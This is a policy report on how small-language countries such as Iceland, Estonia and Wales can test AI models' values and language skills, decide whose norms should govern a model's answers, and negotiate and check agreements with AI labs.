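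Scenarios and survey questions evidently don't always measure the same thing, even in people. Dang and colleagues gave 65 Vietnamese people both, and their survey answers were significantly related to their scenario choices for only six of the ten values tested. Choosing between two options is also quite different from having a real conversation. The April audit came closer to one by scoring free-form advice, but its two automated judges agreed only moderately. A country could improve on the audit by having native speakers read the advice.

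### Almost no small languages

Very few of these studies cover languages with under five million speakers. Wedgwood and colleagues deliberately chose widely spoken ones. The smallest language in the November study is Greek, which has more than ten million speakers. Helwe and others used the official languages of the 50 most populous countries, which excludes Icelandic and Estonian. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) covers more than 30 languages, but most of the languages it uses to represent low-resource communities, such as Urdu and Punjabi, have many speakers.

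Slovenian, with roughly two million speakers, is one of the few small languages in which models' values have been tested. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) tested open models in 14 languages and found them most left-wing and libertarian in English. In Slovenian they were more centrist or right-leaning, depending on the model. Results from one language are not enough to show how models behave in small languages generally.

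*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which presents a Baltic developer's model for 34 European languages, reports that existing multilingual bias tests leave out Latvian, Lithuanian and Estonian. Lillepalu and Alumäe say their Estonian benchmark tests ability rather than social values, and they call for further study of bias.

Survey data from people, needed for the comparison, already exist for several small countries. Wightman and colleagues used European Social Survey data that include 842 people in Iceland, 1,293 in Estonia and 1,248 in Slovenia, but they asked the models the questions only in English. Iceland could ask the same 47 questions in English and Icelandic, with and without naming the country. Asking each version of each question 20 times would produce 3,760 answers per model, and a program could collect and score nearly all of them.

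On a single question with 842 respondents, a figure of 55% has a margin of error of about ±3.4 points, so the last 3-point gap in the invented example could be due to chance. By the formula used for safety tests, detecting the 4-point language effect in that example would take about 2,100 answers in each language, drawn from many differently worded prompts.

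## Deciding whose norms should govern the model's answers

Even if a survey shows that a model's advice is more individualist than most Icelanders' views, the finding doesn't settle whether the lab should change the advice or who has the right to ask for a change. The lab could apply one standard worldwide, a national government could set the rules for its country, the speakers of a language could set them together, or each user could decide.

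### The case for each

The best argument for a single standard is that facts are the same in every country. People whose government censors the press gain the most from a chatbot that the government can't edit. A single standard is also easier to check. Labs set it out in a behaviour document, a published statement of how their models should act. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, argues that a public text lets people tell whether an odd answer is a fault or a policy, and gives them something definite to criticise.

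The argument for letting national governments decide is that they are accountable to voters. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens have contributed wording, and a group drawn from the company's departments approves the result. OpenAI collects public feedback, but Estonians cannot vote out its staff as they can their own government, which already sets the school curriculum and the law on hate speech. A foreign company needs a good reason to exempt its chatbot from a law that binds Estonian newspapers.

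A government doesn't always represent the people who speak a language, and may be hostile to them. Speakers also know things a minister may not, such as when a word has become an insult or a polite phrase sounds cold. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Culturally-Grounded Governance for Multilingual Language Models*, argue that existing rules for AI mostly assume English-centred data and users who are alike, and they want labs to answer directly to language communities.

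One argument for letting individual users decide is that people in the same country disagree, so a single national setting would suit many of them badly. OpenAI also argues that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. Users can ask for a religious or secular view, but many never will, and nobody can ask for a fact they don't know is missing, so somebody still has to choose the default.

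### How OpenAI divides authority

OpenAI's rules combine these answers. The October 2025 Model Spec gives each rule or instruction a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). The developer example in this table is invented.

| Level | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | No help with weapons of mass destruction |
| System | OpenAI | Rules that depend on the user's age |
| Developer | OpenAI, or the developer who gave the instruction | A ministry limits its chatbot to questions about tax |
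| User | Users and developers, by asking explicitly | Taking an objective point of view |
| Guideline | Users and developers, even by implication | Not avoiding a topic because it is controversial |

OpenAI gives governments no separate level of authority over its models' answers. A ministry that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's models counts as a developer, as a company would. Otherwise, a government can influence the answers only by persuading OpenAI or passing a law that OpenAI has to follow.

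OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) explains how this applies to localisation, the adaptation of one global model to a country's language, laws, curriculum or customs. It first lists limits that hold in every deployment, including systems made with governments. OpenAI will not let its models enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out using them for large-scale manipulation or to weaken people's participation in civic life, and promises to protect users' privacy.

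OpenAI makes further promises for its consumer products, such as ChatGPT. Localisation may change the language or tone of an answer, but not the substance or the balance of facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. ChatGPT must also mark anything added. People should still have easy access to reliable information that matters for their safety.

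These promises have gaps. The 2025 Model Spec prevents localisation from overriding any rule above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance", so a law can override such a rule but a minister's request cannot. The rule against avoiding controversial topics is only a guideline, so localisation could override it, although an evasive answer might still break the higher rules on objectivity and honesty.

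OpenAI encourages developers, and organisations that manage their own ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow the consumer promises but does not require it. The promises therefore might not cover a version for schools, such as the one OpenAI is piloting in Estonia, unless the contract includes them.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the two versions and finds the universal limits unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same. In an addition that matters for small countries, the model should now follow relevant social norms by default and use context, such as earlier conversations, to work out what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). But it should take a particular viewpoint only when a user explicitly asks for one.

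Under these rules, a question in Icelandic could reasonably lead the model to follow Icelandic custom and address people by their first names. But the choice of language would be a poor reason to assume that the user wants a patriotic account of the cod wars. The hard part is deciding which norms are "relevant" when Icelanders disagree. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI accepts its models do not yet fully follow the document. A country should therefore test the models' answers as well as read the rules.

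### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic relies less on rules and more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training and calls the final authority on its vision for Claude, has no counterpart to OpenAI's localisation policy. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to act ethically in a way that people from many traditions would recognise as sensible and "culturally savvy" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). Anthropic also asks Claude to help people on their own terms and to avoid flattening the differences between cultures.

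According to Anthropic's summary, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the constitution recognises three sources of instructions: Anthropic, operators and users. Operators are organisations that build products with Claude. They can change its default conduct within Anthropic's limits, and users can change it further within the operator's limits. A government that builds a service with Claude has the same status as any other operator. Claude should still tell users when it can't help with something, even if it can't give the reason. OpenAI goes further when ChatGPT omits something for legal reasons, promising users a notice that includes the reason.

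This approach could work better than a rule in family matters. A woman who asks in Icelandic about caring for her father might have grown up in Reykjavík or Manila, and a sensible adviser would ask about her situation before assuming what she owes him. But outsiders can more easily check whether a model follows a rule about omissions than whether it has been culturally savvy. Anthropic has begun to measure the results in *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), which compares the values Claude expresses in 300,000 conversations by model and language.

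Anthropic wrote the constitution for its main, generally available models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A government that ordered a special version of Claude would need to ask which parts still applied.

Both companies have put their documents in the public domain, so a language institute could copy either text, mark the sentences that fit badly with its country, and send the lab proposed wording and test questions. That would be more useful than a general complaint that the model is too American.

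### Where tone ends and substance begins

Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs offers a good test of OpenAI's distinction. A model might name Leifur Eiríksson when asked "Hver fann Ameríku?" in Icelandic, but it would probably name Christopher Columbus when asked "Who discovered America?" in English. In Spanish, it would call him Cristóbal Colón. Switching from English to Spanish would change only the form of the name, while switching from English to Icelandic would give the user a different person and a date about 500 years earlier.

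The question is ambiguous, so neither name is simply wrong. The ancestors of Indigenous Americans arrived many thousands of years before either man. Norse sailors reached North America around the year 1000, and Columbus's voyage of 1492 began lasting contact with Europe. A full answer in any language would include all three facts. The Icelandic version could start with Leifur and give more detail about the sagas, since an Icelandic reader is likely to have him in mind.

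Order is harder to classify, since some people read only the first sentence. The 2025 Model Spec treats deliberately withholding information as dishonest if the information would materially change the user's understanding. A tester could therefore translate the Icelandic answer into English and ask whether its readers would believe something different. By that test, putting Leifur first is harmless if Columbus and the first Americans follow, but leaving them out is not. If the user demands a single name, the model has to choose a meaning of "discovered", and OpenAI's distinction between tone and substance doesn't settle which.

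The stakes are higher when an Estonian, Latvian or Lithuanian student asks about 1940. In June of that year the Soviet Union issued ultimatums to the three countries and sent in troops. Only approved candidates could stand in the elections that followed, and the Soviet Union annexed all three states in August. The Soviet government said the three states had joined voluntarily, and Russian officials have repeated the claim.

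An objective answer shouldn't give the two accounts equal weight. Under the Model Spec, the model should give views attention in proportion to their acceptance and the evidence for them, and avoid false neutrality. In the closest example, which concerns Tiananmen Square, an acceptable answer describes the protests and massacre of 1989 and mentions Chinese censorship. Refusing to discuss the subject breaks the rules, as does describing the square pleasantly without mentioning the killings. Similarly, the model should tell the student about the ultimatums and the troops, and present voluntary accession as a claim, not an established fact.

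Much else about the answer can vary. An Estonian version can focus on events in Tallinn and use the terms in the Estonian curriculum, while a Latvian one focuses on Riga. A sympathetic tone is also reasonable with a student whose great-grandparents were deported. But a translator can change the substance of an answer, without adding or removing a fact, through a word choice that looks like a matter of style. Writing that Estonia "joined" the Soviet Union accepts the Soviet account, while calling the event an "occupation" makes a legal claim that the Baltic states uphold.

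The same rule would bind a Baltic government. Suppose its education ministry wanted an account of the Soviet and German occupations that left out the local people who helped the Nazis murder Jews. Each remaining sentence could be true, but students would misunderstand their country's history. Democratic governments can also want such omissions, and a common standard protects their citizens from them.

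In the third case, a government asks a lab to leave out lawful content. OpenAI's policy gives no grounds for removing content from ChatGPT simply because a government dislikes it. The government can, however, restrict its own service to a particular purpose. A tax office can reasonably tell its chatbot not to discuss elections, but it should not let the chatbot explain a tax while concealing the usual arguments against that tax.

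A government can also turn the request into a law, which makes the content unlawful. In Estonia, parliament would debate the law publicly and there would be a chance to challenge it in court, but elsewhere a decree may be enough. Apart from the universal limits, the February policy gives no test for telling a fair law from an abusive one, so much depends on the notice to the user. If a law bans opinion polls in the week before an election, a user who is told that poll figures are missing knows exactly what to look for. A user who is told that "material insulting to the state" is missing may not know what was left out, because the phrase could cover almost anything.

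### American neutrality

One objection to a global standard is that it reflects its makers' culture. Models' default answers about everyday norms already tend to lean American, and so do some of the Model Spec's examples. One example concerns affirmative action. In another, a user asks whether it is all right to celebrate Independence Day, and the approved answer begins "Absolutely!"

The larger problem is deciding which questions count as open. The Model Spec tells the model to stay neutral on whether euthanasia should be legal but to state clearly that slavery is wrong. Smacking children is harder to classify, because Iceland and Estonia forbid parents to do it while American states allow some physical punishment at home. An answer that balanced both sides might seem strange to Icelanders even if Texans found it neutral.

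OpenAI can reply that under its rules the model should already mention relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives on moral questions. So an answer for a parent in Iceland should start with the fact that smacking is illegal there. But that would not remove the assumption that smacking is open to debate. The objection is a good reason to let other countries revise the standard, but a weak reason to have no common standard. American assumptions affect advice about raising children much more than they affect accounts of what happened in Tallinn in June 1940.

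### National control and censorship

The United Arab Emirates shows what national control could mean. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, on a version of ChatGPT that would speak the local Arabic dialect and have content restrictions that fit Emirati law and values. One person involved said a key goal was for it to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's".

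A chatbot that did so on disputed questions would break the promise about substance and balance that OpenAI had published three days before eWeek's article. The stated goal comes from one unnamed person, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI agreed to. OpenAI had a commercial reason to please its partner, since MGX, an investment firm backed by G42, had bought shares in it the previous October.

The report also describes two safeguards. The standard ChatGPT would remain available in the country, with changes only where Emirati law restricts content, and it would tell users when a legal restriction affected their request. These safeguards would protect users by letting them compare the two versions, but would work less well if schools and government offices provided only the local one.

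In its March 2026 explanation, OpenAI committed never to use system messages, its own instructions to the model, to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. eWeek says the Emirati version was made by post-training, which changes the model itself. The February policy covers localisation by any method, but a country that relied only on the promise about system messages would overlook changes made by post-training.

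Supporters of national control can fairly point out that Iceland, unlike the Emirates, has a free press, independent courts and elections that governments lose. But a lab would find it awkward to give Iceland's government power over a model's answers while refusing the same power to the Emirates, especially if the Emirates were the larger customer. Small democracies are probably safer with a rule that limits every government, including their own.

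### When language and country don't match

The Icelandic ministry suggests that a model's knowledge of culture may often depend on the language of the conversation, but warns that this won't always be appropriate, because very different cultures can share a language. People within one country also have many different backgrounds. In Iceland, roughly 72,000 people, or 18% of the population, speak Icelandic as a second language. A Polish electrician may write to a chatbot in Icelandic to practise the language, without asking for Icelandic views on religion.

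Some languages are spoken in several countries. More than 40 million people speak varieties of Kurdish (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi, 2026, *Versteasch du mi?*), and they live in several states with a history of suppressing the language. If each government set the rules for a model's answers in its own territory, the model might give Kurds different accounts of their history depending on which country they live in.

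Letting one government control the answers in each language would be worse. Many people in the Estonian city of Narva speak Russian at home. If Moscow controlled the answers in Russian, a student there could read in Estonian that the Soviet Union occupied Estonia, and in Russian that Estonia joined voluntarily.

A user's language can still help the model decide how to write an answer, including which greeting, examples and technical terms to use. For legal questions the model needs to know where the user lives, and for moral ones it is better to ask about the user's views than to guess them. This suggests dividing authority over the model's answers. A common standard should govern facts. National law should apply within the country, with a notice when anything is removed. Speakers of the language should have the main say over usage and what counts as an insult. Users should be able to choose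 the perspective the model takes on questions of personal values.

### Speaking for Sámi or Welsh

Giving speakers the main say raises the question of who represents them. A lab will usually want to deal with one organisation, and Iceland can send a minister. Sámi and Welsh speakers have no independent state to represent them, although both groups have elected institutions.

Norway, Sweden and Finland each have a Sámi parliament, elected by people who identify as Sámi and have a personal or family connection to a Sámi language. These parliaments have a much better claim to speak for the Sámi than a ministry in Oslo does. But many of their voters don't speak a Sámi language, and Russia recognises no equivalent body. Of the several Sámi languages, Northern Sámi has most of the speakers and Skolt Sámi only a few hundred, so a joint committee that decided by majority could easily neglect Skolt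 Sámi.

Wales has its own parliament and government, and a commissioner whose job is to promote and protect the use of Welsh. But fewer than one in five people in Wales speak Welsh, so most of the voters who choose the government don't speak it. The commissioner is closer to the language but isn't elected. It would be reasonable for the commissioner's office to advise a lab on usage, and for the elected institutions to decide anything that restricts content.

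Some communities have no such bodies. About 300,000 people in northern Italy use South Tyrolean dialects of German in everyday life. Platzgummer and colleagues explain that language technology largely treats these dialects as part of German and rarely tests them separately. A German government panel could speak for standard German without knowing how people text each other in Bolzano. Platzgummer and colleagues see whether models should handle such varieties as a political question, and propose that developers report how much worse their models perform in dialects.

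A lab could start with a panel of speakers from each country and each main variety, publish how it chose them, and give them a narrow task, such as deciding whether a word is offensive or a translation sounds foreign. The panel would have no mandate to choose a political outlook for everyone who speaks the language. The community may also want to refuse to take part, as Te Hiku Media refused to share its Māori recordings, and the lab should not then look for a more agreeable representative.

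### Letting the public judge toxic speech

Iceland's ministry wanted the public to have a say in which kinds of speech models should learn to avoid, because it thought technology companies should ideally not decide this alone. In September 2024 it was preparing a campaign in which people would use a website to help identify toxic and biased Icelandic text. An earlier campaign, with the president as its patron, had collected thousands of hours of recorded speech from volunteers.

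Local judgement is valuable because some biases don't appear in English, so English tests can't detect them. Icelandic adjectives have a gender, for example, and the ministry cites research in which language models tended to choose the feminine form for certain adjectives describing bad character.

The public's ratings could enter post-training through the score that a lab uses to rank possible answers. Suppose that volunteers' ratings train a small model to estimate the probability, *t*, that Icelanders would find an answer toxic. The lab already has a score for helpfulness, *h*. It could then train the chatbot towards answers with a high value of

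*R* = *h* − *λt*,

where *λ* (lambda) sets how heavily toxicity counts.

In an invented example, answer A has a helpfulness score of 3 and a 60% chance of seeming toxic, while answer B to the same request scores 2.5 with a 10% chance. If the weight on toxicity, *λ*, is 0, the lab's training favours A. If *λ* is 1, both score 2.4. If *λ* is 2, A scores 1.8 and B scores 2.3, so the training favours B. Icelanders would supply the ratings, but the lab would decide how much they mattered. A country that wants real influence should ask for the weight as well, or at least for test results from before and after the training.

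The ratings can also go into a written rule with examples, or into a test that the lab runs without training on it. Those are safer first steps if the ratings are few or inconsistent. The volunteers would be judging comments written by people, whereas a model may be asked to translate a slur for a historian or explain one to a teenager. If the lab penalised every answer that contained the word, the model would refuse legitimate requests like these.

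Counting votes can also let the majority outvote the people an insult is aimed at. Suppose 1,000 volunteers, 50 of them immigrants, rate a joke about immigrants. If 45 of the immigrants and 285 of the other 950 volunteers find it toxic, the total is only 33% and the joke passes. If the two groups count equally, the figure is 60% and it fails. Neither method is neutral, so Iceland could publish both figures. It could also invite a random sample of residents as raters, so that an organised campaign could not decide the result.

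Finally, volunteers asked to rate toxicity can end up rating opinions. They might flag a rude attack on the government's fishing policy because they support the policy. To check, the organisers could show other volunteers a polite version of the same criticism. If those volunteers also flag it, they are objecting to the opinion, and a lab that trained on their votes would be changing the substance of its model's answers.

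## Negotiating the agreement and checking that it is kept

A lab may have made no promise to act on a country's text, tests or norms, even when the text and tests are good and the country has a clear idea of whose norms should apply. Estonia's ministry said it had no separate deal with Meta over the national corpus, and the published accounts of Iceland's work with OpenAI describe cooperation without listing any duties. Other agreements between governments and AI companies cover schools, language data, public offices and research grants.

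### What governments and companies have agreed

The table shows what the parties and the press have reported about six arrangements. The full contracts may contain more.

| Arrangement | Does it bind? | Data | Testing | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian schools with OpenAI and Google | Yes, on student data | No training on student data; storage in agreed data centres | User surveys and an independent risk analysis | Local curriculum, within OpenAI's general rules |
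| Wales with OpenAI | No duties announced | Wales shares open data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Icelandic teachers with Anthropic and Google | Six-month trial, voluntary for teachers | Information for teachers on privacy | Short teacher surveys every few weeks | Information on Icelandic language and culture |
| OpenAI for Countries | A general offer | Data centres in partner countries | Not mentioned | ChatGPT localised for each culture |
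| Chile with OpenAI | No | To be agreed | To be agreed | To be agreed |
| Microsoft's grant for Icelandic | A grant for stated work | Open licences | Three safety tests, run on all major models | Tests adapted to Icelandic conditions |

Estonia obtained the firmest terms. Fintech Baltics News reports that, under a partnership from February 2025, OpenAI supplies Estonian schools with technical support and ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for education. The first phase of the school programme, AI Leap, was meant for 20,000 students and 3,000 teachers, according to *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*, from Estonia's Ministry of Education and Research. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* reports that OpenAI and Google had to sign agreements on how they handle student data. The ministry also negotiated with the French lab Mistral, whose product was not ready, and is still willing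 to add a European supplier.

Estonia could insist on these terms partly because European privacy law is strict and partly because it was offering the companies access to upper secondary schools across the whole country.

The ministry, university researchers and OpenAI adapted ChatGPT Edu into a learning app, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. The app opened to all students in the programme in late January 2026. By March, 7,700 had activated accounts and just under half of them used it each week, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. In May the education minister said about half of the 20,000 students were using it.

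Early opinions of the programme are mixed. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's November report, gives the first year's survey results. Of 828 teachers who responded, 794 used AI for work, and the 723 who estimated how much time it saved them gave an average of 1.8 hours a week. The student app did worse. In a survey of 182 people, it scored 3.07 out of 5 for satisfaction and −27.5 as a net promoter score, which is the percentage of users who would warmly recommend a product minus the percentage who are unenthusiastic or critical. This sample of the app's users is small and may not be representative.

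Schools also differ widely. A participant in the programme's student scheme interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools, and wrote in Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) that people at some of the schools did not know how to create an account.

OpenAI is also piloting a localised ChatGPT for Estonian students that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. The company does not say whether this involves training the model differently or only giving it new instructions and materials.

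Wales announced a data partnership with OpenAI in June 2024. The partners promised to build open data archives that would improve how AI models handle Welsh (Welsh Government, *ChatGPT learns Welsh*, 2024). Indeg's *AI and the Welsh language* (2024) reports that by December the work had mostly consisted of sharing open data, although OpenAI had also used its models to transcribe Welsh handwriting for the National Library of Wales.

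The Welsh Government's review of 2024–25, *Welsh technology and artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), lists the same two results. It gives no before-and-after scores for Welsh and names no model that OpenAI trained on the data. Wales makes its language technology freely available to everyone, so OpenAI did not have to promise anything to get it. The result of the government's work with Microsoft is easier to check, because anyone can see whether Teams, the company's meeting software, offers simultaneous interpretation.

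The Icelandic school pilot was much smaller than its publicity suggested. Anthropic described it as a comprehensive national pilot that gave "teachers across the nation" access to Claude. *Iceland’s AI Pilot in Education*, a correction from the European teachers' union federation ETUCE, put the number at about 260 teachers using Claude and 300 using Google's Gemini, or roughly 7% of the country's primary and secondary teachers. The pilot was due to run from October 2025 to April 2026, and the Icelandic authorities had not decided whether to use the tools afterwards. *Anthropic to bring its AI to hundreds of teachers in Iceland* (Min, 2025) reports that the government did not disclose the cost.

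In ETUCE's *Preparing Teachers for the Age of AI*, the Icelandic Teachers' Union lists the first results as greater confidence with AI among teachers, more collaboration across schools and more say for teachers in education policy. These benefits do not include any change in Claude's Icelandic.

In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a broader offer that included data centres, a customised ChatGPT for citizens and a start-up fund (OpenAI, 2025). In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, the company's data-centre project, and so help maintain American leadership in AI. This may not suit a country of 400,000 people that mainly wants models to use its language more grammatically.

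Deals under the programme vary enormously, and a document's title is a poor guide to its value. Chile's science ministry signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 17 November 2026 to explore AI in its paperwork, train civil servants and support start-ups. It contains no investment or purchasing commitment, and the two sides will decide later what each provides, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*. OpenAI's agreement with Singapore is also called a memorandum, but it comes with a company commitment of more than S$300 million, according to *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*, from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information.

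The most useful arrangement for testing is a small grant. In January 2026 Microsoft awarded about six million krónur, roughly $50,000, to an Icelandic project as part of LINGUA, a programme that funded 11 projects in ten countries. The University of Iceland will adapt three established safety tests to Icelandic, run them on all the major models and publish the results on a dashboard. According to the university, foreign companies had sometimes held back from supporting Icelandic because, without such tests, they could not tell whether their products' answers met their safety standards.

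### Terms worth asking for

Going by these public descriptions, no lab has promised a small-language country that its next model will be better at the language, or even that the lab will check whether it is. The terms below would fill some of the gaps. Their time limits are suggestions.

| Term | Draft wording | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Use of data | Within 30 days of a release, the company states whether it trained the model on the country's data, at which stage and in what amount | Partial: Iceland knows which GPT models used its text |
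| Scores | The company runs the agreed tests on every new model and shares the scores and answers | Partial: OpenAI's developers used Iceland's tests |
| Early access | The country may test a near-final version for ten working days | Yes, for Icelandic volunteers and safety evaluators |
| Publication | The country may publish its results; the company may remove trade secrets and delay publication by at most 30 days | Yes, for safety evaluators |
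| Notice of changes | The company gives 30 days' warning before it retires a model or changes a rule on language, law or culture | Partial: OpenAI publishes revisions of its Model Spec |
| Contact | Each side names a responsible person and a deputy, who answer fault reports within ten working days | Partial: Chile and OpenAI plan a joint team |
| Loss of access | The company warns the country as early as the law allows and hands over its materials in a reusable format | None in the six arrangements |

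A lab should report how much of a corpus it used and at which stage of training, because it could truthfully claim to have used the corpus after training on a tiny sample. The Icelandic Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs also wanted developers to publish the minimum amount, type and format of data that would make a meaningful difference. Ideally, a country would have this information before it spends years building a corpus.

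The ministry wanted labs to include tests in smaller languages as standard when they report a model's performance. Until they do, a contract can require a lab to report the scores for one language. The model's answers matter as much as the scores, because someone who speaks the language can check whether the automated judge marked them correctly.

Advance notice of changes is most valuable to a ministry that runs a service on the model. Thirty days is enough to rerun the tests and adjust the instructions. A lab sometimes can't wait that long, for example when it has to fix a security flaw overnight, so the clause needs an exception for urgent changes that requires the lab to explain them afterwards.

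A plan for loss of access can make it easier for a country to switch models, though it can't make a company defy its own government, as the limits on foreign access in June 2026 showed. If Estonia owns the instructions, lesson materials and tests behind its learning app, it can move them to another model. A country should also test its backup once a year by running the service on an open model for a day. Otherwise, it may discover during a crisis that the backup does not work in its language.

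All of these terms need a consequence if the company ignores them. A buyer can hold back part of its payment. A country that supplies unpublished text can hand it over in batches, and release the next batch only when the lab has reported on the last one. This won't work for text that is already under an open licence.

### What outside evaluators have obtained

The best precedents for early access and publication come from AI safety. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

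In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains that each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication.

Anthropic's terms for METR give stronger access, while OpenAI's cover more organisations. A language institute needs to be able to send a few thousand questions to a near-final model, as Iceland's volunteers did with GPT-4 before its release, and to publish a bad score. It doesn't need staff inside either company. The delay is the main thing to improve in OpenAI's terms, because a report held back for half a year could describe a model that nobody uses any more.

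These evaluators examine risks that could affect everyone and give a lab's safety claims some credibility, so the lab gains much more from their work than from a test of its model's Icelandic grammar. But OpenAI has itself argued for outside checks in schools. According to the Korean summary, the report introduced by OpenAI's *Closing the AI guidance gap in education* advises governments to provide for independent evaluation that suppliers cannot refuse. Estonia could reasonably quote that advice when it next negotiates, and ask for a test of the app's Estonian as well as of what students learn. The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics has already done an independent analysis of the programme's risks, which AI Leap has put on its website.

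### Testing again after each release

A country has to repeat its tests because a newer model can be much worse than its predecessor, as Claude Sonnet 4 was at Estonian declension.

Smaller drops are harder to judge. Suppose a model gets 430 of 500 questions right and its successor gets 410, so the score falls from 86% to 82%. If the two results came from independent samples of questions, the standard error (the typical size of a difference due to chance) would be

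√(0.86 × 0.14/500 + 0.82 × 0.18/500) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 percentage points. The drop of 4 points is about 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

However, both models answered the same 500 questions, so the country can compare them question by question. Questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, don't help to show which model is better. Let *b* be the number that only the old model got right and *c* the number that only the new one got right. The difference in standard errors is then roughly

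(*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*).

In each of these cases the new model gets 20 fewer questions right:

| Only the old model right (*b*) | Only the new model right (*c*) | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 15 | 2.8 |
| 60 | 40 | 2.0 |
| 75 | 55 | 1.8 |

The first two results pass the threshold and the third does not. If the models' results differ on only 50 questions, a net loss of 14 questions, or 2.8 points, is enough to pass the threshold. With independent samples, the score would have to fall by about 4.6 points.

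This comparison requires the old model's answers to every question, so the institute should save them before the company retires the model. It should also run the old model twice, because a model may answer differently the second time. If two runs of the same model differ by 14 questions, a similar gap between two versions could be due to chance.

Scores can change even when the model has not. If the institute replaces its automated judge, for example, it needs to grade the old answers again with the new one. Asking matching questions in English helps to show whether a fall in scores is specific to the language. A fall in both languages suggests that the model has become weaker in general or that its settings have changed.

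More tests also mean more false alarms. With six independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The institute can guard against this by repeating any test that shows a drop, using questions it has kept in reserve. If the drop appears again, it should send the lab the questions that the old model answered correctly and the new one did not.

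### How agreements go wrong

A signing ceremony gives the lab publicity before it has done any of the work. After that, the government has less to offer and may be reluctant to admit that little has happened. Chile and OpenAI will set their goals and first work plan after signing. A small country would do better to agree on the work plan before holding the ceremony.

Agreements can also depend too much on particular people or companies. From February 2024 to July 2026, responsibility for the Welsh language moved between four differently named ministerial posts. In July 2026 the latest minister told the Welsh parliament that she was writing to big technology companies to discuss the next steps, according to the Welsh Government's updates page, *Welsh language technology and artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). The page does not mention OpenAI. Iceland worked with OpenAI through one software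 company, Miðeind. This made the work quick to organise, but a public institute should keep copies of the tests, results and correspondence in case such a company closes or changes its business.

Even when a model improves, it is hard to tell whether the lab added the country's text, collected more from the web, or built a better model. Training a frontier model twice, with and without the text, would cost far too much. A country with unpublished material can run a cheaper experiment by sharing a randomly chosen half of it and keeping the rest until after the next release.

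Suppose the national archive writes 400 questions about facts that appear only in its unpublished documents, 200 for each half. The old model gets 40% right on both halves. The new one gets 60% on the shared half and 50% on the other, where it improved perhaps because it is better at guessing. The text accounts for about 10 of the 20 points gained on the shared half. With 200 questions per half, that 10-point difference is just large enough to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. The experiment measures only knowledge of those documents, so it would not detect a general improvement in grammar, which would raise both scores equally.

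A country can use a model widely without influencing its behaviour, though the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries* reports that 44,000 educators in Kazakhstan sent 1.5 million prompts in a month, about 34 each. These figures show that teachers tried the product, but not how well ChatGPT writes Kazakh or whether OpenAI changed anything in response.

Estonia's agreement bars OpenAI from training its models on student data, so however many students use the app, their conversations won't improve the models' Estonian. That is a sensible trade-off for privacy. A country that wants both privacy and better language skills in the model could ask a few hundred adult volunteers to correct the model's answers under a separate agreement, as Iceland did on a smaller scale. Eurydice, a European education network, reported in November 2026 that AI Leap was expanding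 across general and vocational schools, which gives Estonia a good occasion to ask for such an agreement.

### Why labs prefer loose agreements

A lab has some good reasons to avoid binding terms. It cannot guarantee a score, because training that improves one ability can weaken another, and the lab may notice only at the end of training. A promise that Icelandic will never get worse could force the lab to delay a model for everyone because of one language.

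Other countries will also want whatever a lab promises to one of them. If Iceland gets ten days of early testing, Estonia and Wales will ask for the same. Fifty countries could test at the same time without adding to the delay, but the lab would still have to read 50 reports in the busy weeks before a release. And a precise account of which text went into a model could help competitors, or rights holders preparing a lawsuit.

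These arguments are stronger against promising results than against reporting them. The lab could agree to run one automated test per language, give the word count as a range instead of an exact figure, and explain any drop in score that a question-by-question comparison confirms. If the country has built the test well, this would take an engineer at most a few days per release. If the lab still refuses, the country can test the model on release day and publish the score itself, unless the lab's terms of use forbid it. The country should therefore read those terms before it signs anything.
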